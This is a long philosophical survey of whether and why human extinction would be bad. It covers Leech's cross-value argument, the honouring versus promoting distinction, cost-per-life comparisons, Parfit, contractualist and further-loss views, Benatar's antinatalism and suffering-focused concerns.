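Extinction may not be the only disaster that someone who values art should worry about, even if she cares about the distant future. People usually single it out because they expect humanity to recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, and that this depends on economic and social conditions. If the population stayed small after a terrible war, the war could prevent nearly as much art in the long run as extinction would.

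### Honouring and promoting

Leech's strong conclusion also assumes that people ought to bring about as much of what they value as they can. Many people don't think of their values this way. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes honouring a value, which means living by it, from promoting it, which means increasing the amount of it in the world even if you have to go against it yourself.

Pettit uses pacifism as his example in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), where he writes "instantiate" instead of "honour". A pacifist who honours non-violence refuses to fight, even if the refusal leaves more violence in the world, while one who promotes it might wage a war to end all wars. The two often agree in practice. Quakers, who honoured non-violence, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted to promote it, both opposed the First World War but disagreed over the Second.

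A woman who values friendship might have to choose between visiting a sick friend in hospital and attending a meeting on laboratory safety. If she wants to promote friendship, she might attend the meeting, because the world could contain billions of friendships after her death, but if she wants to honour it, she visits her friend. Leech therefore limits his argument to consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one that promotes the best outcome. The argument applies to them almost regardless of which outcome they think best. He admits that nobody really knows how many people aren't consequentialists.

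The philosopher Theron Pummer thinks this exemption is too generous. In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, a post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, he quotes John Rawls's remark that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Pummer argues that any minimally plausible ethics of duty or virtue must include some concern for promoting good outcomes. He concludes that it must also give people strong reasons to reduce existential risk, at least when they can do so without harming others or damaging their characters. Leech replies that he can't see how such an ethics would differ from disguised utilitarianism.

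Pummer is surely right that people who believe in duties can also care about results. A doctor who would never kill one patient to save five still wants to save as many as she can by permissible means. But she can care about results in this way and still spend her evenings with her children, so her concern doesn't make preventing extinction her first priority. Pummer claims only that preventing extinction is "very important", and doesn't say how it ranks among other aims.

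A moral view can also forbid extinction directly, rather than because survival promotes something it values. Riedener finds such a duty in the theology of Thomas Aquinas. On this view, God gives humanity as a whole a duty to have children, although any individual may remain celibate. If people drove themselves extinct, they would fail in that duty completely and for ever. They would also commit the sin of pride, by overestimating their control over their weapons or machines and by making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Riedener thinks many Christians who reject Aquinas's views on sex and suicide could accept these conclusions.

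His case covers extinctions that people cause themselves, and the charge of pride would make little sense if an asteroid killed everyone. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* summarises an interview in which the philosopher S. J. Beard gives a related reason. Letting humanity end would betray earlier generations, who worked in the trust that later ones would benefit. Someone who accepts this has a reason to deflect the asteroid too.

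Other duties might come before preventing extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) mentions, but does not develop, a possible reply to longtermists, which is that duties to repair past wrongs take precedence over duties to promote the welfare of the far future. For example, a country might owe compensation to people whose land it took, and have no right to spend the money on asteroid defence instead. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect asteroids saved future lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. If saving lives is that cheap, Thorstad finds it hard to believe that nearly every other duty comes first.

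Greaves and MacAskill turned this thought into a general principle, which Mogensen calls the stakes-sensitivity argument in *Staking Our Future*. Roughly, an agent ought to take an option that would do vastly more good than the others if it requires little personal sacrifice and violates nobody's rights. Many people who honour their values could accept this. But the argument depends on the size of the benefit, so Thorstad thinks the objections from duty become stronger once smaller estimates replace the astronomical ones.

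It may also matter to whom a duty is owed. Breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, while giving too little to charity may wrong nobody in particular. Floris (2026) asks whether people in the distant future already have a moral status that would let us owe them duties as we owe duties to each other. If they do, their interests aren't a concern only for consequentialists, because anyone who takes duties seriously has obligations to them too. But it wouldn't follow that we must make sure they exist, just as you can owe your grandchildren a clean river without owing it to them to bring them into existence.

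### Who else can decline the argument

Leech exempts several other groups, some of them too quickly. Egoists think that each person should pursue only their own good, but extinction would kill them along with everyone else. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower each American's chance of dying by one in a million. An egoist would be foolish to fund it alone, but if 330 million Americans shared the bill, each would pay about $3. American government agencies will typically spend over $5 million to save a life, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death worth over $5. An egoist who values her own life at that rate should vote for the programme, though she may also try to avoid paying her share.

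A similar point applies to people who think their responsibilities to those close to them outweigh the interests of any number of distant strangers. By his own values, a father with this view would be right to refuse to sell the family home to pay for pandemic research. But a pandemic that caused human extinction would kill his children too, so, like the egoist, he has reason to support a small tax to fund that research. Both views excuse people from large personal sacrifices, but not from supporting public policies like this one.

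Nihilists believe that nothing is morally good or bad. They have no moral duty to prevent extinction, so their exemption holds. But most of them still love people and want things, which may lead them to support the same tax.

Satisficers think that having enough of a good thing matters a great deal but having more doesn't matter at all. Leech exempts them from this argument, although he finds their view less plausible than the idea that more is always better. The exemption fits someone who thinks the world needed only one Bach, because they have nothing further to protect. But a satisficer who wants there always to be people who can hear Bach played well has as much reason to prevent extinction as the art lover.

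People who are certain that nothing can affect the chance of extinction are also exempt, but Leech requires them to be well over 99 per cent sure. That threshold may be too high. In the donor example, safety was a hundred times better than art if humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the donor is 99 per cent sure that the safety programme will achieve nothing, safety is no better than art.

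Leech once exempted people who were equally sure that extinction wouldn't happen. He dropped this exemption after Toby Ord argued that a very low risk implies a very long future, which makes any reduction more valuable. But he does exempt people who refuse to use probabilities and expected value in moral decisions. That exemption is plausible for a one-in-a-million gain but less so for a one-in-six risk, because people can refuse to play Russian roulette without a theory of expected value.

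The clearest exceptions are people who think life is bad on balance, such as antinatalists and some negative utilitarians (who care only about reducing suffering). Leech also exempts some deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, if they think humans do it more harm than good. They could welcome a disaster that killed only humans but would have to oppose one that killed everything. A reader added that the brightening sun will probably destroy plants and animals within a billion years unless people shade the Earth or take other species elsewhere. Leech suspected that deep ecologists want nature to take its own course, however it ends. In Pettit's terms, they would be honouring nature rather than promoting it.

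Pummer thinks even people with an exemption should doubt it. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that only her own pleasure matters still gives a 10 per cent chance to views on which extinction would be terrible, and he thinks this gives her a fairly strong reason to help prevent it. His argument is reasonable, but she should also give some weight to the views on which extinction would be good.

### The same argument with cruelty in it

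One of Leech's readers noticed that the argument also works in reverse. Cruelty is bad in itself, and the extinction of life would end it permanently. So extinction would be good, if only for that reason. The same reasoning applies to pain, injustice and loneliness, and people with very different values could all accept a version of it.

Leech answered that few people treat the absence of something bad as their primary value, whereas almost everyone has something on the list of goods. The reader replied that even more people have something on the list of bads, and that people agree more about what is bad. A Quaker and a soldier may disagree about courage, but both hate the torture of children. Leech then said that since most people don't think it would be better never to have been born, they must either believe the good outweighs the bad or not have thought about it enough.

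The reply is fair, but it changes the argument. The original version was attractive because people didn't have to weigh their values against anything else. Once they have to weigh art and friendship against cruelty and pain, they need a view about how much of each the future will contain, and some may conclude that extinction would be better. Without that weighing, we can conclude only that almost everyone has some reason to prevent extinction and some reason to welcome it.

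A few of the goods on Oesterheld's list can fit either version. An empty planet has no wars, no lies and no inequality. Extinction would bring perfect peace if peace is only the absence of war, but would destroy it if peace means people living together well. So if someone says she values peace, equality or safety, we don't yet know whether that value requires anyone to survive.

The distinction between honouring and promoting a value also limits the argument from cruelty. Someone who honours kindness will not kill eight billion people to end cruelty, because killing them would be extremely cruel. People who honour their values can therefore decline both arguments. They need not devote their lives to preventing extinction, and they would never cause it.

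### Whether present lives are enough

A person who doesn't care about future generations could still prioritize preventing extinction if it were a cheap way to save people alive today. Lewis estimated the cost in 2018, when the world had 7.6 billion people. By his rough figures, they had an average of 32.5 years left to live, or about 247 billion years in all. If spending $1 billion reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 7,600 lives and 247,000 years of life, at a cost of about $132,000 per life or $4,000 per year of life.

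Lewis used ranges of values instead of single numbers and estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. At the mean, saving a life costs about $300,000. In the discussion of Leech's post, a reader took Lewis's cost to be $100,000 per life and compared it with $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Lewis thought that reducing existential risk was probably not the best use of money for someone who cares only about present people, but that it compared well with additional spending on health care in rich countries.

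More recent figures for bed nets are slightly higher. Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 could save a life from malaria. The table compares this with the cost per present life of three safety programmes. The first uses Lewis's figures, and the other two assume a population of eight billion and the risks that Ord gives for this century. The $250 billion programme comes from a 2017 biosecurity study that Thorstad discusses, and the $3 billion for artificial intelligence is an optimist's guess.

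| Programme | Cost | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this year's extinction risk by one in a million | $1 billion | 7,600 | $132,000 |
| Cut a 3 per cent risk from pandemics by a hundredth | $250 billion | 2.4 million | $104,000 |
| Cut a 10 per cent risk from artificial intelligence by a hundredth | $3 billion | 8 million | $375 |
| Bed nets against malaria | – | – | $5,000 |

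Two people who care only about the living could therefore disagree completely about extinction because one expects safety work to be much cheaper. The last two safety programmes also look cheaper than they are, since many people now alive will have died of something else before the century ends. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is a better buy if it costs less than $400 billion. The first part of that reduction may be cheap and the rest expensive, so a donor could reasonably fund the cheap part and then go back to bed nets.

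Counting future people does less to justify spending on preventing extinction if the world stays dangerous. The study of biosecurity counted everyone who might live in the next million years and, using its highest estimate of the danger, put the cost per year of life at between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculated this assuming that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century and that the programme reduces only this century's risk. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for global health. With the study's lowest estimate of the danger, it rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

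Governments use a more generous standard than donors. If the United States values each citizen's life at $5 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $16.5 trillion to it, because the cut would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports more effort to prevent catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism. They add that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk.

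So the value of present lives probably justifies far more public spending on safety, but it doesn't clearly make safety the best use of a private donation. It also gives no special reason to focus on extinction. For someone who counts only the living, a plague that kills 99 per cent of people is 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everyone, and it may be much more likely. She might prefer better hospitals and vaccines to a refuge that would let a few thousand survivors carry on the species.

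### Agreeing without shared reasons

An art lover, a Thomist and a frightened egoist could each support preventing extinction for a different reason. Political philosophers have studied this kind of agreement for decades, because citizens of a free country have to live under the same laws even when they don't share a religion or a view of the good life.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls calls his ideal an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons from their own worldview. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because she thinks faith has to be free, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasts this with a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, the Catholic would go on defending the atheist's freedom even if Catholics had the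 power to take it away.

An overlapping consensus on extinction would need a principle that people could accept as binding, such as "no generation may let humanity die out if it can reasonably prevent this". Bostrom's definition of existential risk wouldn't work, because it depends on what counts as "desirable future development", and a villager who is happy with the technology she has may not want any further development. People would also have to keep to the principle when their circumstances changed. The Thomist probably would, because he thinks causing our own extinction would be a grave moral failure. The art lover might not, because if she came to believe that later generations would lose all interest in art, Leech's argument would give her no reason to want them to exist. A successionist who needs humans only until machines can run their own power stations would support the principle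 only until then.

Rawls also limited the consensus to reasonable worldviews, whose adherents are willing to live with others on fair terms. Leech's argument has no such limit. It gives a racist a reason to help humanity survive so that racism can continue, but other people have no reason to want his support for that purpose.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, describes a less demanding kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on what to do in a particular case and leave the deeper theory unsettled. They may all want to protect an endangered species, although one thinks God made it and another hopes to find a medicine in it. On extinction, they would need to agree on only one measure at a time. The art lover, the Thomist and the egoist could all support a rule that companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA, and none of them would have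 to accept a general principle about humanity's future. But they would have no shared way to decide how much to spend, or what to give up when a safety measure conflicts with free speech or the treatment of malaria.

Sunstein also describes the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitution writers do this when they guarantee freedom of speech without settling whether it protects libel. People can likewise agree that we should prevent human extinction but disagree about what that requires. One of Pummer's readers asked him whether saving the world would allow humanity to evolve gradually into another species. Pummer answered that he was concerned with sentient life, not humanity as such. He had in mind a catastrophe that would quickly wipe out all sentient life on Earth, so a plague that killed only humans would not count.

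## What would make human extinction bad

According to *‘Humanity’*, many philosophers assume that human extinction would be bad and move straight on to how to prevent it. Those who ask why it would be bad give very different answers, which lead to different views about which kinds of extinction to prevent and how much to give up to prevent them.

Torres first distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which is like the difference between dying and being dead. One person may fear a painful death but be untroubled by no longer existing, while another would be troubled by it even if she knew she would die in her sleep.

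Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. This is Torres's consensus view, and even most people who think a world without humanity would be better accept it. People disagree about whether anything else makes extinction bad. On equivalence views, nothing else does, so it doesn't matter in itself that nobody is left afterwards. On further-loss views it does matter, because the world then lacks something it could have had.

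Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason why many people suspect that the deaths are only part of what would make human extinction bad. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

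The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further-loss view in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, and surveys suggest that they do. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

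In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and the larger war would also kill the remaining 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. But the 80 million survivors of the smaller war could have descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people would live over the next ten million years if the population stayed the same and people lived for a century on average. If the survivors would have rebuilt, the larger war would prevent all those lives too. Someone who gave each of them only a fifty-thousandth of the weight of a death today would still agree with Parfit that the difference between the two wars is greater, since together they would count for as much as ten billion deaths.

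A person can hold a further-loss view and still disagree with him. She may think the main thing we would lose is the chance to complete physics, which would be sad but much less bad than 7.92 billion deaths. People who hold further-loss views agree that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, but they disagree about how much worse.

### When only harm counts

The philosopher Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, defended an equivalence view in the 1960s. He later summed up his position by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If everyone freely decided not to have children, he saw nothing bad in the result and no duty to keep humanity going.

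Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a rule only because of what it does to some individual. They can't object on behalf of the universe, or add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two. The loss of civilisation, apart from its effects on people, does not burden any individual. A rule that lets us not create someone does not burden that person either, because if we don't create them, they never exist. So on this view, extinction would not be wrong if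 it had no unwanted effects on living people.

These views can still treat most extinctions as the worst thing that could happen. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks the terror and pain of dying out may give us very strong reasons to prevent extinction. People struggle to feel the size of such a disaster, since a fourth death in a shooting affects us more than the two-millionth in a war.

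Torres also thinks catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind from all others. An equivalence theorist can accept this if the difference lies in what the victims experience. In hard times people comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. The last people could not say this, and they would know that nobody would remember them or finish what they had started. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), who ends up alone in the world after a plague, is distraught partly because he is lonely.

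### What the world would lose

For people who accept the total view, the largest loss is the happiness of everyone who would have lived later. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw that, on this view, extinction would be terrible even if it harmed no one alive. He thought there was nothing obviously wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

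In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature are. He contrasts this view with the aim of maximising the number of happy lives, and his answer doesn't depend on how many people there will be. Someone who understands why a rainforest is valuable will want it to last, even if nobody is worse off without it. Frick thinks we should similarly want humanity to survive and flourish, though not to struggle on in misery.

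People who have no interest in a great future can still accept Frick's view, because a few hundred million people living well on one planet could apparently preserve what he values. But people who want to conserve humanity may have a stricter idea of what survival requires. Mogensen points out that they would naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people now alive, so humanity would be gone if our descendants became completely alien to us.

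Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on later generations more than we realise, since much of what we do has value for us partly because we expect people to come after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would find this deeply upsetting, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher whose work might produce results in fifty years would have little reason to continue.

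Losing heart at the prospect of extinction harms the living, so Narveson and Finneron-Burns can count it too. But it wouldn't happen if everyone died without warning. Scheffler has other reasons to care about extinction that would still apply. He thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, so people who love singing, jokes and friendship have reason to regret a world without them. He also thinks the value of humanity gives us reasons, independent of our particular attachments, to keep the chain of generations going.

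Toby Ord gives several grounds for preventing extinction in *The Precipice* (2020), partly so that readers who reject one can accept another. Extinction would harm people now alive and destroy a future that could be far better than the present. It would also break a partnership between generations, in which each inherits knowledge and institutions from the last and passes them on. A civilisation that risked its own survival would be reckless on a huge scale. And if we are alone in the universe, we may be the only beings who will ever be able to act on moral reasons.

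The last two grounds depend least on how good later lives would be. But the claim that humans are the universe's only moral agents would fail if astronomers found a thousand other civilisations, making our survival much less important on that ground, and nobody knows whether any exist. The partnership between generations doesn't depend on this. S. J. Beard thinks extinction would betray earlier generations. In a 2020 paper, Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argued that those generations' sacrifices will be worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. This seems too strong. Someone who died fighting slavery in 1863 helped people who were then enslaved, and an extinction centuries later would not undo that. The argument is more plausible for work whose benefits have yet to arrive, such as storing seeds for a future famine.

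### Whether people who never exist have a claim on us

Finneron-Burns and Frick both deny that extinction is wrong because it would prevent happy people from existing. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that contractualism does not require them to deny this.

One could reply that not existing is as bad for someone as having a life with no good or bad in it. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because it would make almost everything wrong. If a man catches a later train home, he and his wife may conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. The child who was never conceived would have as strong an objection as someone forced to live an empty life, and nearly every rule would face objections from such people.

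They prefer an idea from a paper by Parfit that came out in 2017, after his death. Parfit thought a happy life can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. According to his wide person-affecting principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. Suppose a couple could have a daughter who would love her life. If they have her, her life is good for her. If they don't, nobody is worse off, but nobody receives that benefit either. The reason to create her is that her life would be good for her, so it doesn't require a complaint from someone who doesn't exist.

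Beard and Kaczmarek add that this kind of claim could be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway. A doctor could then treat a sick child before helping a couple conceive, even if the new child would gain a whole lifetime. This would keep the interests of possible people from overwhelming everyone else's.

A contractualist can answer that we owe a justification only to people who will actually exist. Beard and Kaczmarek call this position legitimate and concede that they can't force her to change her mind. But if they are right, contractualism alone doesn't settle whether a painless extinction would be wrong, so she needs to defend her position with a further view about whether we can wrong people by failing to benefit them.

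Their exchange with Frick concerns the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. When officials decide whether to make a road safer, they count the people whose lives they would save but not those people's descendants, even though the descendants' total wellbeing would usually be much greater. Frick takes this as a sign that most of us are neutral about extra lives.

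Beard and Kaczmarek think that officials ignore the descendants because they know almost nothing about how those lives would go. They point out that officials also ignore the descendants who would be miserable, which neutrality about happy lives doesn't explain. They add that people do count the wellbeing of the unborn in other cases, such as research to prevent inherited disabilities. This example is weaker, because someone can care how well future people live without caring how many there are.

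### The infertility pill

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines a similar argument by Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst outcome that could realistically happen. McMahan uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives every living person the best possible life but makes them all infertile. In Roberts's version, living people have a wellbeing of 10 if they take the pill and 8 if they don't, but without the pill a great many later people will exist with a wellbeing of 10.

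McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse, even though it is better for everyone who exists. He infers that the explanation must involve the people who would never be born, and that they matter for their own sakes, not merely because they would add to total happiness.

Most people agree that it would be bad, for the child's sake, to create a child who would only suffer. McMahan argues that we should reason in the same way about a child who would flourish, and conclude that there is something bad about not creating her.

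Roberts agrees that both children matter, and even that coming into existence would benefit the happy one. But she thinks McMahan's explanation is incomplete, because he still has to show that every loss counts against the outcome in which it happens, even if the person who suffers it never exists there. Her alternative, the loss distinction thesis, is that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists there at some time. A miserable child exists in the outcome in which he suffers, so his suffering counts against it. A happy child misses out only if we don't create her, and then she doesn't exist, so her loss doesn't count. Roberts thinks this fits what most of us believe, that people don't have to have children but must treat them well if they do.

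McMahan's other argument is about a distant planet that we could populate. It is statistically certain that most people there would have good lives and a smaller number would have bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing and the bad ones count against settling the planet, settling it seems wrong however many people would flourish. McMahan finds this hard to believe, as most people probably would.

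Roberts replies by considering each possible settler separately. If nine in ten will have a life worth 10 and one in ten a life worth −10, each faces a gamble with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. She compares this gamble to a parent's choice to accept a small risk of disaster for her child in return for a high chance of a much better life. The parent's choice is permissible even if it turns out badly, and Roberts thinks settling the planet is permissible for a similar reason.

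She still ranks the settled planet as a worse outcome than the empty one, because some of the people on it are miserable. This is a serious problem for her view, because any long human future will contain some miserable lives. Her reasoning seems to imply that even a future in which nearly everyone flourishes would be worse than an extinction that harms nobody. Beard and Kaczmarek raise the same problem for Frick's neutrality. If good lives don't count in favor of a future and bad lives count against it, adding a population much like our own makes the world worse.

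McMahan's position also has a difficulty, which he admits in a passage Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction will be weaker than many people think, but if the reason to create a happy person is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

One possible answer is that the reason to create each happy person is weak, but many weak reasons add up. If a couple don't want a baby, their wishes could easily outweigh the reason to create one happy life, but extinction could prevent 500 trillion lives. On this view, someone could have no duty to become a parent and still have a very strong reason to stop a plague that would kill everyone.

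Roberts objects to adding up lives in this way. She asks whether someone who mistreats her child could make up for it by having twenty more, and thinks no number would be enough. Her example is persuasive about mistreatment, but it may show only that children have a right not to be mistreated. It doesn't show that 500 trillion happy lives would count for nothing when deciding whether to prevent extinction.

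### How much humanity itself could be worth

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that extinction would be bad because of the good lives it would prevent. He thinks Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard are wrong to add another value, such as the value of humanity itself or of making past sacrifices worthwhile.

Fanciullo imagines that everyone now alive will live out their lives, and that humanity will either die out by about 2200 or continue indefinitely. If all later lives would be miserable, extinction is clearly better. He expects his opponents to agree, and also to prefer extinction if every later life would be just barely not worth living. If every later life would be just barely worth living, survival is better. He then moves between the last two futures by changing one life at a time, and asks at what point extinction becomes better than survival.

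For someone who counts only wellbeing, this happens when the total falls below zero. Someone who also values humanity itself has to choose between two uncomfortable answers. She could say it happens at the same point, but then humanity's special value is so small that a change in one barely tolerable life can outweigh it. Or she could say it happens later, but then she needs a reason for picking one point over another.

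Suppose there are a million lives, each worth either 1 or −1. If half are good and half are bad, their total value is zero, and turning one good life into a bad one lowers it by 2. If humanity's own value is 1,000, survival is better than extinction until 500 good lives have turned bad, when the two are equal. If its own value is 10, they are equal after five. Fanciullo objects that nobody can say why that value should be 1,000 rather than 10.

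Fanciullo's opponents could say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, for example, but they may not have been exact equals either, since one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. Fanciullo answers that there would still be an arbitrary point at which a future stops being hard to compare with extinction and becomes definitely worse.

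Fanciullo admits that this doesn't prove his opponents wrong. Humanity might have a definite value that we don't know. His objection also applies to many ordinary beliefs. Most people think an old cathedral is worth preserving even if that leaves people somewhat less comfortable, but nobody can say exactly how cold they would have to be to justify burning its pews for heat. People who count only wellbeing have a similar problem, since they have to decide how many pleasant afternoons make up for an hour of torture. Fanciullo's objection is a good reason to be unsure how much humanity itself is worth, but a weaker reason to think it is worth nothing.

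### Three ways to die out

How much these disputes matter in practice depends on how humanity ends. It could end through a war and famine that kill everyone over several years, through an instant, painless death that comes without warning, or because everyone freely chooses not to have children and the last person dies in old age about 120 years from now.

| How humanity ends | Equivalence view, if death harms the person who dies | Equivalence view, if it does not | Further-loss view |
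|---|---|---|---|
| War and famine | Extremely bad | Extremely bad, because of the suffering | Bad for the same reasons, and for what the world loses |
| Instant, painless death without warning | Extremely bad | Not bad | Bad, whether or not death harms the dead |
| Everyone chooses to have no children | Not bad, if the last people live well | Not bad, if the last people live well | Bad, and on the total view usually far worse than any number of deaths today |

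All of them condemn the war and famine. A donor who accepts Narveson's view and one who accepts Parfit's could both help fund a treaty to prevent the war, although the second would probably be willing to pay much more.

Whether equivalence theorists would condemn an instant, painless extinction depends on whether they think death harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it doesn't, because while we exist death hasn't happened, and once it has happened we no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him would see nothing bad in everyone dying this way. But most philosophers think death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On their view, even a painless extinction would take decades of life from billions of people. Finneron-Burns also counts death itself among the burdens people can object to. So most equivalence theorists would agree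 with further-loss theorists that such an extinction would be bad.

Philosophers disagree about universal childlessness. Narveson sees it as merely the result of enough people making a choice they are entitled to make. Sidgwick considers it an enormous crime, and Frick considers it the end of something irreplaceable. If humanity were either to die out this way or to go through a war that killed four billion people and then recover completely, an equivalence theorist would greatly prefer the childless world, since nobody in it is killed. Someone who accepts the total view and expects a long and happy future would have to say that the war is the better outcome.

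The division would be less sharp in a real case. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to nurse them, grow their food or repair their power stations, and Scheffler would expect many of them to despair. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it is always wrong to have children, worries enough about this to suggest that people might be justified in having a few more so that the population could shrink gradually. An equivalence theorist can therefore object to most realistic versions of childlessness, but her objection would disappear if the last people could be given comfortable and contented lives, for example by robots.

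People can also think an outcome bad without thinking that anyone may be forced to prevent it. Beard and Kaczmarek note that many people believe nobody should be forced to have children, whatever the circumstances. Someone who would deeply regret the end of humanity can agree, and would then differ from Narveson only over milder measures, such as whether to spend a tenth of national income on persuading people to have larger families.

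People therefore agree most widely that extinction would be bad when it comes through violence or disease, and most of them still agree if the deaths are painless. That agreement largely disappears if nobody suffers or dies early. Someone asking the public to help stop an engineered plague needs only the consensus view, but someone who wants people to have more children so that humanity continues has to argue that a world without people would be bad.

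## Views on which survival could be worse than extinction

Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them, and those described here want no artificial or posthuman heirs either. They can accept the consensus view that dying out might be horrible, but they deny that the world would be worse without us. They argue that coming into existence always harms the person who does so, that the future may contain too much suffering, or that humans do too much damage to animals and nature.

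### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar's argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) compares pain and pleasure with their absence. Benatar sets it out in four steps:

1. Pain is bad when somebody feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when somebody feels it.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to enjoy that.
4. It isn't bad when there is no pleasure, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

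Benatar compares a woman's life with the case in which her parents never conceived her. If she exists, she has pains, which are bad, and pleasures, which are good. If she doesn't, the absence of her pains is good, and the absence of her pleasures isn't bad. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm.

Benatar's case against bringing people into existence doesn't depend on how much pain their lives contain. The philosopher Campbell Brown quotes him as saying that a life with only good in it "is neither a harm nor a benefit" compared with never existing. On Benatar's view, a single pinprick would make that life worse than never existing. According to Roberts, if we ought to choose the better outcome, an antinatalist must say that we are obliged to choose extinction, even if all the people who would otherwise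 have lived would have been happy and harmed nobody.

One objection is that a person can be worse off only compared with another state she could be in, and not existing isn't a state anyone can be in. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* gives this objection and Benatar's answer, that the absence of pain can be good even if nobody is there to appreciate it. He claims only that coming into existence is bad for those who do, not that people who never exist are better off.

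The standard objection is that steps 3 and 4 use different tests, and that applying either test to both steps removes the asymmetry. In step 3, the absence of pain seems good because the woman would have hated the pain. By that test, the absence of pleasure is bad, because she would have loved the pleasure. In step 4, Benatar asks instead whether anyone is deprived. By that test, the absence of pain isn't good, because nobody is relieved.

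Someone who accepts all four steps can still resist the conclusion. Suppose the woman's life would contain 30 units of good and 10 of bad, a net value of 20. If she never exists, the absence of the bad is worth 10 and the absence of the good is worth nothing, so existing is still better, by 20 to 10. Benatar has to reply that the 30 units are no advantage over never existing, which is what he says about the life without pain. That reply is consistent, but it's harder to believe than any of the four steps.

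He has another argument that doesn't need the asymmetry. The abstract of *Why it is better never to come into existence* mentions the quality of human life and the unreliability of people's judgments about their own condition. If our lives are worse than we think, we have a reason to have fewer children now. That reason would lose its force if later lives became much better, but the asymmetry would still imply that it is better not to create them.

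### Too much suffering

Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. Its strictest form, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. On a less strict view, happiness can compensate for ordinary pains, but no amount of it could make up for a week of the worst possible torture.

Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who weighs them equally will think it wonderful, but someone who gives suffering 200 times the weight will think it bad. She will think a million such planets a million times worse than one, so she will see the size of the supercluster as a reason not to settle it.

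An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, future people might spread wild animals to other planets to make them habitable, or run conscious simulated minds for research and entertainment. They might also build conscious digital workers and not care how the workers feel. People could do all of this without meaning to be cruel, just as they built factory farms to get cheap meat and caused suffering as a side effect.

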